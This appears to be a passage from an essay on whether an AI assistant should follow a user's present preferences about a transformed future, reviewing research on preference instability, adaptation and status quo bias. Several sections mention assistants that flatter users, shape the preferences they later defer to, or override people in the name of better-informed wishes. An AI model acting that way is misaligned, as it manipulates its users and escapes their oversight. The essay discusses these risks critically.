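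Virtual reality changes the situation as well as its vividness, so if people are readier to do harm for a good cause in virtual reality, the reason may not be that they can see what is at stake. *Goodness behind a wheel* distinguishes the vividness of a virtual environment, meaning its sensory richness, from its interactivity, and a headset usually adds both. On the virtual footbridge, a voice suggested pushing the man and added, "If you're going to push him, do it now", while the people on the track shouted for help. Participants who read the dilemma got neither the voice nor the shouts, and they read it among nine other dilemmas. In the virtual interrogation room, a clock ticked loudly beside a table of instruments, and participants could try one method after another on a suspect who would not talk.

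The two footbridge groups also had different tasks. Readers said whether pushing was acceptable and whether they would do it, while people in virtual reality chose whether to push a figure they knew was not alive. Some may have pushed out of curiosity. Francis and colleagues ruled out the joystick as an explanation by having 40 more people answer written dilemmas with either a joystick or a keyboard. The device made no significant difference. Excitement doesn't seem to explain the pushing either. Heart rates rose more in virtual reality, but the people whose heart rates rose most were no more likely to push.

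In *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality*, Terbeck and colleagues asked people why they had chosen as they did in the footbridge dilemma. Those in virtual reality said more often than those who answered on paper that they had thought about the consequences for the people involved, which suggests that immersion helped them attend to others. But some of them said they had chosen by error or impulse, which nobody in the paper group said. An assistant that treated every push as a sign of what people value would therefore mistake some errors and impulses for values.

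*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, including an experiment by Patil and colleagues in which 40 people faced the same dilemmas in virtual reality and in writing. On average, they chose to sacrifice one person in 95% of the virtual dilemmas and 76% of the written ones. People who began in virtual reality tended to keep their choices when they later read the text, while those who read the dilemmas first changed their answers more. If Maya had entered her scenario before she met the pollster, she might have said yes to the plain question too, and the assistant would have recorded her yes as a present preference.

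### When vividness changes little

The review by Pucci and Gagliardi also describes the closest thing to an isolated test of vividness. Maćkiewicz and colleagues first confirmed the footbridge gap with 82 people. About 53% pushed in virtual reality, while 18% of those who read the scenario chose to. In a second virtual reality test, with 36 people, they made the sights and sounds of the harm from doing nothing more striking and found no significant shift. A test that small could have missed a moderate effect, but the result counts against the idea that people push because they see and hear the victims more clearly.

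In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) compared six ways of asking whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid everyone, varying how abstract the situation was, whether people saw it in virtual reality and how long they had to decide. People made much the same choices whether they read about the situation or saw it. These driving dilemmas do not ask anyone to push a stranger, so the large gap in the footbridge dilemma may have more to do with that act than with immersion in general.

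More concrete wording does not always change people's answers about the future. In an online poll of Americans, only 23% favoured a hypothetical cheap, painless and safe way for people to change their physical appearance however they liked, while 37% opposed it. One version of the question mentioned looking like a celebrity and another mentioned only features such as height and body type, but the results differed by no more than one percentage point. This is a weak test, since naming a celebrity is far less immersive than experiencing a different appearance.

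An average effect near zero can also hide opposite effects. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cites experiments on people in which vivid descriptions of the harm someone would have to do made participants less willing to accept it, while vivid descriptions of the suffering it would relieve made them more willing. Maya's scenario described a morning of choir practice in detail. An equally vivid scenario, with the same facts about the income, could have described her first Monday with nobody expecting her anywhere, and she might still have said no.

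## How reliable everyday answers and imagined answers are

People often answer a hard question differently the second time, even when nothing has happened in between. Maya told the pollster no, but she might have answered differently that evening even if she had spent the afternoon at her desk. So her no may not be her real view, and a different answer after the scenario may not be due to the scenario.

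### Asking the same question again

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often this happens. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 of these choices per session, based on eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six cases appeared twice in every session, with the facts and patients randomly reordered so that people would not remember the cases. The results cover the 404 people who passed every attention check and completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

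The researchers measured each person's response instability, which is the share of their answers to a repeated case that differed from their most common answer. Someone who picks patient A nine times out of ten has an instability of 10%. The maximum is 50%, as a coin toss would produce. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across cases. People were most consistent when nearly all the facts favoured one patient, and less consistent when each patient had several advantages.

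Before-and-after surveys would show even more change than this. If each answer has a 20% chance of departing from the person's usual one, two answers differ whenever exactly one of them departs, which happens with probability

$$2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32.$$

Almost a third of people would then seem to have changed their minds about a hard case, compared with about 11% if the instability were 6%. Maya's question looks more like a hard case than an easy one, since there is a lot to be said for and against a future without paid work.

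A person may answer inconsistently while their priorities stay the same, or their priorities may change. To detect such changes, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, estimating how much weight the person gave to each fact. They then measured how often the models from two sessions would pick the same patient, correcting for chance agreement. Model instability, meaning low agreement between the models, rose slightly as the time between sessions grew. Some participants kept much the same priorities but answered the repeated cases inconsistently, while others answered those cases consistently even though the weights behind their other choices changed.

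Many participants came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have worked out what mattered to them, or may have grown tired and started taking shortcuts. An AI should follow their later choices in the first case and their earlier ones in the second. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers conclude that an AI would also need to know people's reasons.

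### Answers that people build on the spot

Preference reversals, which Ghafouri and colleagues describe, are some of the best evidence that people construct their answers when asked. People choose A over B when they compare the two directly, but give B the higher score when they rate each on a scale. If they were reporting a ranking they already had, the form of the question should not reverse the order.

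Answering a question can also change what a person wants. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research in which people came to value the option they chose more and the one they rejected less, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. They conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation." So if Maya had never thought about the end of paid work before, saying no to the pollster may have turned a vague unease into a position.

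Asking Maya to confirm her answer later might not reveal much either. In experiments reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people who compared AI outputs did not notice when researchers swapped their preferences for the opposite ones. Psychologists call this choice blindness. If it extends to questions like hers, she might approve a record that stated the opposite of her views.

Everyday answers still have some value. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that developers can defensibly train an AI on that preference. Similarly, the best description of Maya's present preference might be that she says no three times out of four. An assistant could use that figure to decide how cautiously to act, though the figure would depend on which contexts someone chose to ask her in.

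### How much change to credit to a scenario

Suppose researchers ask 200 people the pollster's question in the morning and again in the evening. They randomly choose 100 to spend the afternoon in Maya's scenario, while the other 100 spend it as usual. In the scenario group 35 people change their answers, compared with 15 in the other group. Only 20 of the 35 changes can be credited to the scenario, because about 15 people would have changed their answers anyway.

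Nobody can tell which 20 they are. If Maya is one of the 35, and the scenario did not stop anyone from changing, there is a 43% chance (15 out of 35) that she would have said yes that evening without it. Her assistant can't tell from her two answers whether she would have, but it could ask her the plain question on several ordinary days and see how often she says no.

Totals can hide changes in individual answers. In the ordinary group, perhaps 8 people switched from no to yes and 7 from yes to no, so the number saying yes rose by only one and opinion looked stable. A comparison group can also change the conclusion about a scenario's effect, as it did in the Japanese rice-policy experiment. About as many people changed their answers there without speaking as if from 2053 as did after speaking that way.

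### Whether people can act as their future selves

If everyday answers are this unsteady, perhaps the scenario answer should count for more, because people gave it after considering that future at length. That depends partly on whether people in a simulated future respond as they would in the real one. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) call this prospective validity in *The Science Fiction Science Method*. They want behavioural scientists to run more experiments on technologies that do not exist yet, and describe three ways the results could mislead.

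First, participants may be bad at imagining how future users would respond. People often mispredict their own emotions even in situations they know well. Second, the technology may turn out differently. About 20 years ago, surveys asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their minds, but nanotechnology did not develop in that direction. Third, society may change in ways that affect how people see the technology, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more accepting of care robots.

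A more realistic simulation helps only with the first problem. Researchers have moved from written descriptions to pictures, virtual reality and staged encounters. In one encounter, experimenters watching through cameras made the decisions for a robot boss. The most elaborate simulations are purpose-built habitats where people live as if on Mars. Rahwan and colleagues warn that an elaborate simulation may also push participants towards the experimenters' vision of the future.

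For these reasons, Rahwan and colleagues recommend studying technologies that have at least a small-scale prototype and whose effects are moderate and appear quickly. They advise against experiments on treatments that would extend life by centuries, because participants would have to imagine a changed society as well as a new technology. For AI, they suggest studying narrower applications such as medical triage. By this standard, a future without any paid work is one of the worst subjects. A researcher could more credibly test one part of it, for example by paying Maya her usual wage for two months while software did her bookkeeping.

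### Predicting how another life would feel

Health researchers can check people's predictions about an unfamiliar life against reports from people already living it. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared 49 patients with kidney failure, who had dialysis for about three hours, three times a week, with 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that prompted them at random moments to record their mood on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Afterwards, both groups read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated their average mood if they lived that way. The patients also estimated how they would feel if they had never had kidney disease.

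| Average mood | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimated for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimated for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | 0.67 |

*The healthy people's last figure is their estimate for a typical week of their own.*

On average, the healthy people expected dialysis to make them unhappy, but the patients were almost as happy as the healthy people. The small difference in recorded mood could be due to chance. The description was not unfairly gloomy, since the patients' mood estimates for it came close to their own recorded moods.

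The patients made the opposite mistake. They thought they would be much happier if they had never been ill, and happier than the healthy people actually were, even though they had been on dialysis for only about three years on average. Both groups exaggerated how much happier people are without dialysis than with it. Maya may have exaggerated in a similar way twice in one day, when she dreaded the end of her job in the morning and when, that evening, she expected too much from her free weekdays.

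Psychologists often attribute such errors to a focusing illusion. People think about what would change, such as the dialysis machine and the diet, and forget what would stay the same, such as evenings watching television. Riis and colleagues note some evidence against this explanation and put more weight on people's failure to predict how well they would adapt.

However, Riis and colleagues point out that besides good moods, people value meaning, achievement and identity, which may have little to do with how they feel from hour to hour. Maya could correctly predict that she would be cheerful without a job and still not want to give hers up.

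### What people say from inside the change

Other studies ask people to judge their whole life rather than their mood. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* cites interviews by Albrecht and Devlieger with 153 disabled people, in which 54% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Outsiders tend to expect a lower quality of life. In a 1978 study that Riis and colleagues mention, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39.

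The gap is sometimes small. Peeters (2011), in *Mind the gap*, combined 30 studies and found that patients valued health states 0.20 standard deviations higher than people without the illness did. The gap was 0.14 when both groups rated a written description and 0.67 when patients rated their own health, though the second figure rests on only six comparisons. Experience may therefore matter most when people judge their own lives, which include everything a description leaves out. Peeters suggests the larger gap may also arise because people value a condition more highly once it is theirs, as they do with possessions.

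An earlier analysis by Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006) found no significant difference between patients and the public. Peeters thinks the disagreement may come from newer studies and from the earlier team counting several results from the same people. In *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011) suspect that most of the gap comes from how researchers measure it.

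The most obvious explanation for the gap between patients' ratings of their lives and what outsiders imagine is that patients use the rating scale differently. A patient who calls her life "70 out of 100" may mean "for someone with my illness", and may be no better off than outsiders imagine. *Are They Really That Happy?* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2008) tested this with 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither. Everyone rated life with each of 25 problems, ranging from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down. If patients were only using higher numbers, they would have rated life with every problem higher and ranked the problems in the same order as everyone else. Instead, they ranked life with their own disease higher than others did, and their ratings in general were no higher. So different use of the scale does not explain the gap in that study.

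Recalibration can still distort comparisons over time. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout (2013), in *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, followed 44 people with new spinal injuries. Shortly before leaving rehabilitation, the patients predicted how they would rate their health several months later. They marked a line from death to perfect health and answered a time trade-off question, which asks how many of their remaining years they would give up to live the rest in perfect health. Someone who expects to live another 20 years and would give up 5 of them gets a score of (20 − 5)/20, or 0.75.

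On the line, patients predicted 0.75 on average and later gave 0.65, so they seemed to have been too optimistic. On the time trade-off, they predicted 0.68 and later gave 0.69. The time trade-off is harder to recalibrate because a year is the same length before and after an injury. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout conclude that the patients did foresee how they would adapt. But individual errors were large, and even more widely spread on the time trade-off than on the line. Maya's assistant needs to know whether her own prediction is accurate, which it can't infer from an accurate average.

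Adapting to new circumstances can include changing one's preferences. Lacey and colleagues give the example of a woman who becomes disabled, comes to care less about physical activity and more about spiritual pursuits, and is truly happier as a result. Her new rating is honest and she uses the scale as she did before, but her values have changed. Whether such adapted preferences deserve deference is a moral question that better measurement can't settle.

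Experience does not always make people more positive. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) report in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* that people with chronic pain rate it worse than people without it do. The researchers had expected this of conditions that outsiders cannot see. An AI therefore can't correct for poor imagination by assuming that every change is better than it looks from outside. Losing a job might be better than it looks, like dialysis, or worse, like chronic pain.

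People who have had the same experience also disagree about it once their situations differ. *Misremembering colostomies?* reports a survey of 195 people who had had a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Surgeons had later reversed it for 100 of them, and these former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did. They may have misremembered it, as the title suggests, or judged it by the standards of the life they had returned to. If Maya lived without a job for five years and then went back to bookkeeping, her view of those years might change again.

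### Preferences near the end of life

Serious illness also lets researchers follow the same people as their circumstances change. Doctors often ask patients to record in advance what treatment they would want near death, which assumes they will still want it when the time comes. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies covering 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Murali and colleagues attribute these changes partly to projection bias, people's tendency to assume their current preferences will last even as their health, emotions and understanding of their illness change.

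Ordinary inconsistency in patients' answers would produce some of the headline figure. The studies questioned patients between two and seven times. If each answer has a 10% chance of differing from a patient's usual one, 18% of patients will give differing answers when asked twice, and 52% will when asked seven times. In the better studies, each extra round of questions was associated with about 7 percentage points more patients changing their answers. Longer follow-up was not associated with more change, which fits wavering answers better than a slow drift in what patients wanted. But that analysis included only 15 studies, so it could easily have missed a drift.

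Some of the changes do look like responses to events. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. An assistant should treat these two changes differently, since the first group had learnt what hospital was like and the second may have changed their minds because of a mistake.

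Some priorities are also steadier than others. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated the importance of several aims of care three times over 24 weeks. Only 61% kept the same view of how important it was to extend their lives, compared with 86% for being comfortable. Perhaps Maya's wish to spend time with her father is steadier than her opinion about the future of work. If so, her assistant could rely on that wish without first deciding which of her two answers to believe.

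### A month of talking to AI

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned the experience they studied, which was impossible in the studies of illness. Working with OpenAI, they had people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and randomly assigned them to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked. Before and after the 28 days, 981 people said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal matters and whether they would choose to talk to a human. They could say yes to both.

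The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The topics people had discussed made a large difference.

| Daily conversations | Would choose AI, before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 |

The impersonal group serves as a comparison group, like the 100 people who spent an ordinary afternoon. Its members also used ChatGPT every day and answered the same questions twice, so we can attribute a gain of about 13 points to the personal conversations. The groups started at different levels, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for people's initial answers.

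Many more people changed their answers than the overall rise of 6.5 points suggests. The researchers' test statistic implies that about 17% of participants switched to choosing AI and 11% switched away from it. Some of these people must have been wavering.

It is also unclear whether participants came to want something new. In two related experiments, people who had talked to an AI for five minutes about an emotional experience found it more supportive than they had expected, including those who had asked for a human. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70% said they would choose one over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of people who had talked to a stranger. They may have wanted support all along and learnt that an AI could provide it. In that case, their later answer was better informed, and an assistant would have good reason to prefer it.

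But the AI was also the source of that experience. In the month-long study, people were more likely to choose AI at the end if it had validated their feelings more often, even after the researchers controlled for their initial preference and assigned subject. This correlation may not be causal, since people who shared more problems may have received more validation. If validation does cause the change, a company could increase people's preference for its product by making it more agreeable, and their later answers would partly reflect the company's design choices.

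The analysis also covers fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, so people who disliked the daily conversations may have dropped out. Participants gave their final answers at the end of the 28 days, so the preference might have faded once the conversations stopped. Shi and colleagues asked people whom they would choose but did not record whom they turned to, so it is unknown whether anyone phoned a friend less often.

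## The case for deferring to present preferences

Maya's no to the pollster may be unsteady, and her yes inside the scenario may be a poor forecast of how she would live. Her assistant still has to decide whether to pay for the course. The case for following her present preference does not require her to be right about the future. It has four premises:

1. People have authority over their own lives.
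2. That authority belongs to the actual person, not to a hypothetical one who knows more or reasons better.
3. Others can check a present preference by asking the person.
4. Nobody can hold an AI to account if it may override people's preferences in the name of better ones.

If all four are true, the assistant should follow Maya's present preference until she changes it herself. If she still says yes next week, speaking as herself, then yes is her present preference. The argument rules out only acting on what she said inside the scenario, or on what the assistant predicts she would say if she knew more.

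### Authority and the actual person

If people have authority over their lives because they know those lives best, that authority would weaken in a transformed future, where they would lose this advantage. Healthy people similarly misjudged how they would feel on dialysis. An AI with records of thousands of people who had stopped working might predict Maya's mood better than she could.

But an adult may refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends, or marry someone their friends have warned them about. We accept this even when we expect the choice to go badly, because the person will live with the result and because making such choices is part of running one's own life. If the assistant has a good forecast, it has a reason to show it to Maya, but it still needs her agreement before acting on it.

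Maya also has authority only over her own life. She can decide what to do with her savings, but a law reserving occupations for people would bind everyone else too. When the assistant writes to her representatives, it should state her view faithfully, and they should weigh it against other people's. So the first premise can settle what the assistant does for Maya without settling what a government should do about paid work.

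The second premise is difficult to defend because we do sometimes follow a hypothetical person. Doctors ask an unconscious patient's family what she would have chosen. If Maya reached for a bottle of bleach thinking it was water, we would keep it from her because she would not want it if she knew what it was. If a better-informed Maya has authority over the bottle, it is unclear why she has none over the future of work.

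In both cases, though, the person's own answer overrides the guess. The patient can correct her family when she wakes up. Maya already wants not to be poisoned, and she would confirm it within seconds of hearing what was in the bottle. With paid work, the assistant would have to guess how Maya would feel after much learning and reflection, and philosophers disagree about which of her present traits her better-informed self should keep. The further a guess goes beyond what she already wants and could soon confirm, the less authority it has.

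### Checking and accountability

People can correct a false report of their present preferences, though asking them is an unreliable check because their answers waver from day to day. If Maya's assistant records that she wants to keep her job and she doesn't, she can say so. But if it records that a fully informed Maya would want to leave, her denial doesn't show that the record is wrong, because she isn't fully informed.

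An AI that may override people is hard to hold accountable, because it could treat every complaint as a further sign that the person needs overriding.

One objection to the fourth premise is that societies already supervise people who override others' wishes. Courts review what guardians do with a ward's money, and a doctor who treats someone against their will may have to justify it to a tribunal. An AI company could similarly log every override and submit the reasons to independent reviewers.

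Reviews like these work when the reviewers can check the facts, such as whether the patient was delirious or where the money went. They could not check what Maya would want after ideal reflection, and would have to rely on the AI's estimate or another AI's. The fourth premise is therefore too strong. People can hold an AI to account for a brief override based on a stated fact that others can check, but not if it has general permission to pursue the preferences people ought to have.

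Deference doesn't guarantee accountability either, because an AI may shape the preferences that it later follows. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026) point out that people control an AI only if they can override it and notice when they need to. An assistant that flatters its user makes that need harder to notice. They also warn that AI agents may acquire hidden incentives to make users' preferences more predictable. If Maya's assistant talked her into a preference and then deferred to it, she would be giving an order that the assistant had chosen.

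### Preferences that rest on a mistake

Suppose Maya says no only because she doesn't know that a proposed law would give everyone an income. An assistant that deferred to her answer would be working against the security she wants.

The assistant should tell her about the income and ask again. That corrects a belief while still going by what she wants. If it decided that she cares too much about earning her keep, and acted as if she cared less, it would be replacing one of her wants. The two approaches differ if she learns about the income and still says no. An assistant that set out only to correct her belief has then done so, and it should pay for the course.

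Sometimes the assistant has no time to ask Maya first. If the training college goes bankrupt an hour before her fee is due, the assistant can hold the payment and tell her why. Anyone can check whether the college is bankrupt, and Maya can still send the money if she wants to.

Many beliefs about transformed futures are harder to correct. When a worker says "I would be lonely without my colleagues," she is partly making a prediction, which nobody can look up, and partly expressing what she values in her present life. The assistant can describe what happened to people who left similar jobs, but it should also tell her that their experience is weak evidence about an economy in which nobody has a job.

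An AI could also use its skill at correcting people's beliefs to change what they want. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments by Costello and colleagues in which short dialogues with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. They also cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people's views on policy shifted after they wrote with the help of an opinionated language model. Maya's assistant should therefore tell her openly what mistake it thinks she has made and what evidence it has, so that she can show both to someone else before she answers again.

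### Attachment to the familiar

Even if Maya has her facts right, she may prefer the present only because she is used to it. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) use "status quo bias" for an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They describe a survey that asked Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Most chose to keep what they had, including 60.2% of those with the better supply and 58.3% of those with the worse. Only 5.7% of the first group chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the second group had, and 5.8% of the second group chose the more reliable one.

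Philosophers have tested a choice more like Maya's. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse to plug in, which would suggest that they care about more than how their lives feel. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 84% of 79 students given the choice preferred reality.

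People who refused the experience machine may have been defending the life they knew. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard told participants that they had been living in a machine all along and offered to unplug them. Basil Smith later ran a similar experiment with a more varied group of people. Weijers instead asked what a stranger should do after spending half his life in a machine and half in reality, with most of his happiest experiences in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, repeated Weijers's scenario but made the stranger equally happy in either life.

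| Experiment | Situation | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | You live in reality and may enter a machine | 16% |
| De Brigard | You live in a machine; in reality you are in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | You live in a machine; in reality you are a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard | You live in a machine; your real life is nothing like the one you know | 59% |
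| Smith | Much the same, with more stress on having to start again | 71% |
| Weijers | A stranger has lived half his life in each and was happier in the machine | 55% |
| Rowland | A stranger has lived half his life in each and will be equally happy in either | 10% |

The 87% is poor evidence of bias because it comes from only 24 participants and most people would avoid prison whatever they were used to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* nevertheless gives the remaining 13%, who chose reality, as De Brigard's result without mentioning the prison. The other reversed versions are better evidence, because if people simply valued reality, far fewer than half should have stayed in the machine when nothing terrible awaited them outside.

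Familiarity probably explains only part of the change. In an earlier experiment, Weijers asked some students about a stranger who had been offered a place in a machine, and 48% thought he should accept. When the stranger had already spent half his life in one, the figure was 60%. That 12-point difference is barely statistically significant and much smaller than the gap between 16% and 55% in the table.

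Some of the remaining refusals to enter Nozick's experience machine come from people answering a different question from the one he asked. About a third of the students who refused had rejected part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others mentioned people who depended on them. According to *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently.

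Rowland's result shows that people also care about reality for its own sake. Of 81 participants, 73 chose the real life for the stranger, who was equally used to both lives and would be no happier in the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants had no option to answer that the two lives were equally good. But they also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Many people seem to value reality but would give it up for a much happier life. Maya's no may likewise combine habit with something she cares about, so her assistant can't dismiss all of it as bias.

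Some attachment to the familiar is also reasonable. Smith argued that people who stay in the experience machine may be keeping the relationships they have, and *Experience machine experiments* treats this as a possibly rational choice. Nebel (2015) argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that preferring existing things of value can be fully rational. In 1985, Coca-Cola replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind tests, and customers objected because they did not want to lose the old one.

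Nebel adds that better information often would not remove such preferences, because economists find them even when people know as much about the alternatives as about what they have. So even if an AI followed the preferences Maya would have if she were better informed, she might still have the same attachment to the present.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord offer a way to tell a reasoned preference for the present from a mere bias. It starts with a quantity that could go up or down, such as paid working hours. Suppose Maya thinks cutting the working week from 40 hours to 35 would be bad for society. Someone should then ask her about raising it to 45. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is treating 40 hours as a local optimum, a point from which any small change makes things worse.

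Suppose someone who opposes shortening the 40-hour working week also thinks a longer week would be worse. She is treating the present length as a local optimum. Few of the possible lengths can be local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. She could still be right, but she needs a reason. If she can't find one, she should suspect that she favours 40 hours because it is what she knows. If she instead thinks a longer week would be better, this suspicion doesn't apply, since she isn't defending the present length.

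Bostrom and Ord discuss four kinds of reason that might justify staying put:

- Evolution may have already found the best value. This could be true of the size of the human heart, but the 40-hour week is far too recent.
- Changing may cost more than it gains. Maya could point out that wages, pensions and school hours all depend on the present week.
- The possible losses may outweigh the possible gains. She could worry that whoever paid the monthly income would later cut it.
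- The change may not benefit anyone who exists now, for example because it would turn them into very different people.

She could not simply cite the twenty years she has spent learning bookkeeping. As Nebel notes, many philosophers and economists deny that past investment is a reason to continue, because nobody can get it back.

People can easily exaggerate the harms and risks of change, so Bostrom and Ord add a second test. Suppose so many people retire that everyone else would have to work 45 hours a week. The government could bring in AI systems to keep the week at 40, and Maya approves. Years later there are enough workers again, and the week will drop to 35 hours if the AI systems keep running. If Maya opposes scrapping them to keep everyone at 40, she accepts a 35-hour week that AI made possible. She then has a strong initial reason to accept one now, even without the shortage. Her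 answer already takes account of the harms and risks of a shorter week, so she can't appeal to them again without explaining why they are worse today.

But the pollster asked about a future with no paid work at all. Bostrom and Ord concede that their test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. Maya could think 30 hours better than 40 and still think zero would be a disaster. Clarke (2016) also argues, in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought.

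It also matters whether Maya's no is a judgement about society or a preference about her own life. Bostrom and Ord designed the test for judgements about which outcome is better overall. In an experiment they describe, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could swap. About 90% kept what they had, and Bostrom and Ord allow that this may be harmless attachment. The assistant can fairly ask Maya for reasons if she says the end of paid work would be bad for society. But if she says she likes her job and wants to keep it, she may need no further reason. Nebel, however, restates the test so that it covers preferences too.

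An assistant can use the test and still defer to Maya. It can ask her about the 35-hour and 45-hour weeks, explain why her answers might suggest a bias, and follow whatever she then decides. Failing the test would give her a reason to reconsider, but it wouldn't show that her yes in the scenario was right.

### When systems hold on to old values

If everyone's AI assistant serves what they want today, a society may stop revising its values. Tomašev and colleagues studied this risk with a mathematical model and simulations. Most of the simulations ran for 10,000 steps and contained 1,000 people, each with an AI assistant. They represented each person's values as 60 numbers, 40 for values that matter across society and 20 for those of the person's own community.

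At each step in the model, a person's values drift at random and move towards those of their social contacts and towards whatever values best fit current conditions. The assistant also pulls them towards its picture of the person, which is a running average of their past values. Conditions change too, gradually or in sudden shocks. People do better when their values fit the conditions, and they hand more tasks to an assistant whose picture of them is accurate.

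For one person in steadily changing conditions, the researchers' equations imply that the person's values end up behind by

$$\text{lag} = \frac{1}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right) \text{ steps},$$

where $w$ is how fast the person learns from conditions, $\alpha$ is how strongly the assistant pulls, and $\lambda$ is how fast it updates its picture. With the researchers' standard value of $w = 0.05$, a person without an assistant is 20 steps behind. The standard assistant, with $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both 0.1, doubles that to 40. Raising the pull to 0.5 makes it 120.

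In the simulations, too, the stronger the assistants' pull, the worse people's values fitted the changing conditions and the longer people took to recover from a shock. Recovery times rose sharply when a strong pull was combined with slow updating. After an extreme shock, people with a weak pull recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". Because the assistant still agreed with its user, the user had no reason to notice that both were out of date.

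The slowdown can spread to society when its norms depend on what people already value. In the researchers' equations, if institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn, norms change half as fast as they would under outside pressures alone. With the standard assistants, they change only a third as fast. The researchers call this "double stagnation" because people and institutions hold each other back.

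These results depend heavily on the model's assumption that whatever values fit current conditions are the right ones. Under that assumption, resisting change always makes people worse off. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some real shifts are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that assistants anchored to older values might protect people from them. So although the model shows how assistants could slow change, we can't use it to judge whether a particular change should be slowed.

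The harm also comes from influence and outdated information, and deference requires neither. Tomašev and colleagues use "alignment strength" to mean the assistant's pull on its user's values. An assistant that carried out Maya's instructions without influencing her would have an alignment strength of zero. If the standard assistant fully updated its picture of the user at every step, the lag would fall from 40 steps to 22, close to the 20 without any assistant. The formula is therefore a stronger argument against serving old preferences than against serving present ones, provided that the assistant keeps asking what the user wants. The researchers also recommend faster updating, though they warn that it could make the system swing back and forth.

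They also propose that an assistant should weaken its pull whenever its user's values no longer fit current conditions. In a real society, someone would have to judge which values fit. If the AI made that judgment, it would have much the same licence that the fourth premise is meant to guard against.

Asking people often what they want cannot undo decisions that are hard to reverse, such as closing the training colleges. A defender of present preferences therefore also needs a safeguard against permanent commitments based on a single answer.

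### When there is nothing to defer to

Maya may have no preference about a transformed future. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some values cannot be compared on a single scale. Maya values both independence and time with her father, and she may never have decided how much of one she would give up for the other. If so, her "no" to the pollster would not reflect a settled preference.

The experience-machine studies give this view some support. The share of people choosing the machine ranged from 10% to 87% depending on the story. *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) describes how hedonists use such results to deny any widespread intuition against the machine. People may have firm views about prison and about being deceived without having a firm view about simulated lives in general.

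Having no preference differs from being indifferent. If Maya were indifferent between the two futures, a slightly higher monthly income in one would make her prefer it. If she can't compare them, a little extra money won't give her a preference. An assistant that treats her as indifferent could then commit her to a future for a trivial advantage.

The user's silence also doesn't permit the assistant to act on its own view instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow standards for a good assistant, agreed on by the people it affects, rather than try to maximise its user's preferences. A good human assistant whose employer had not made up her mind would explain the options, ask again later, and avoid committing her to a choice in the meantime.

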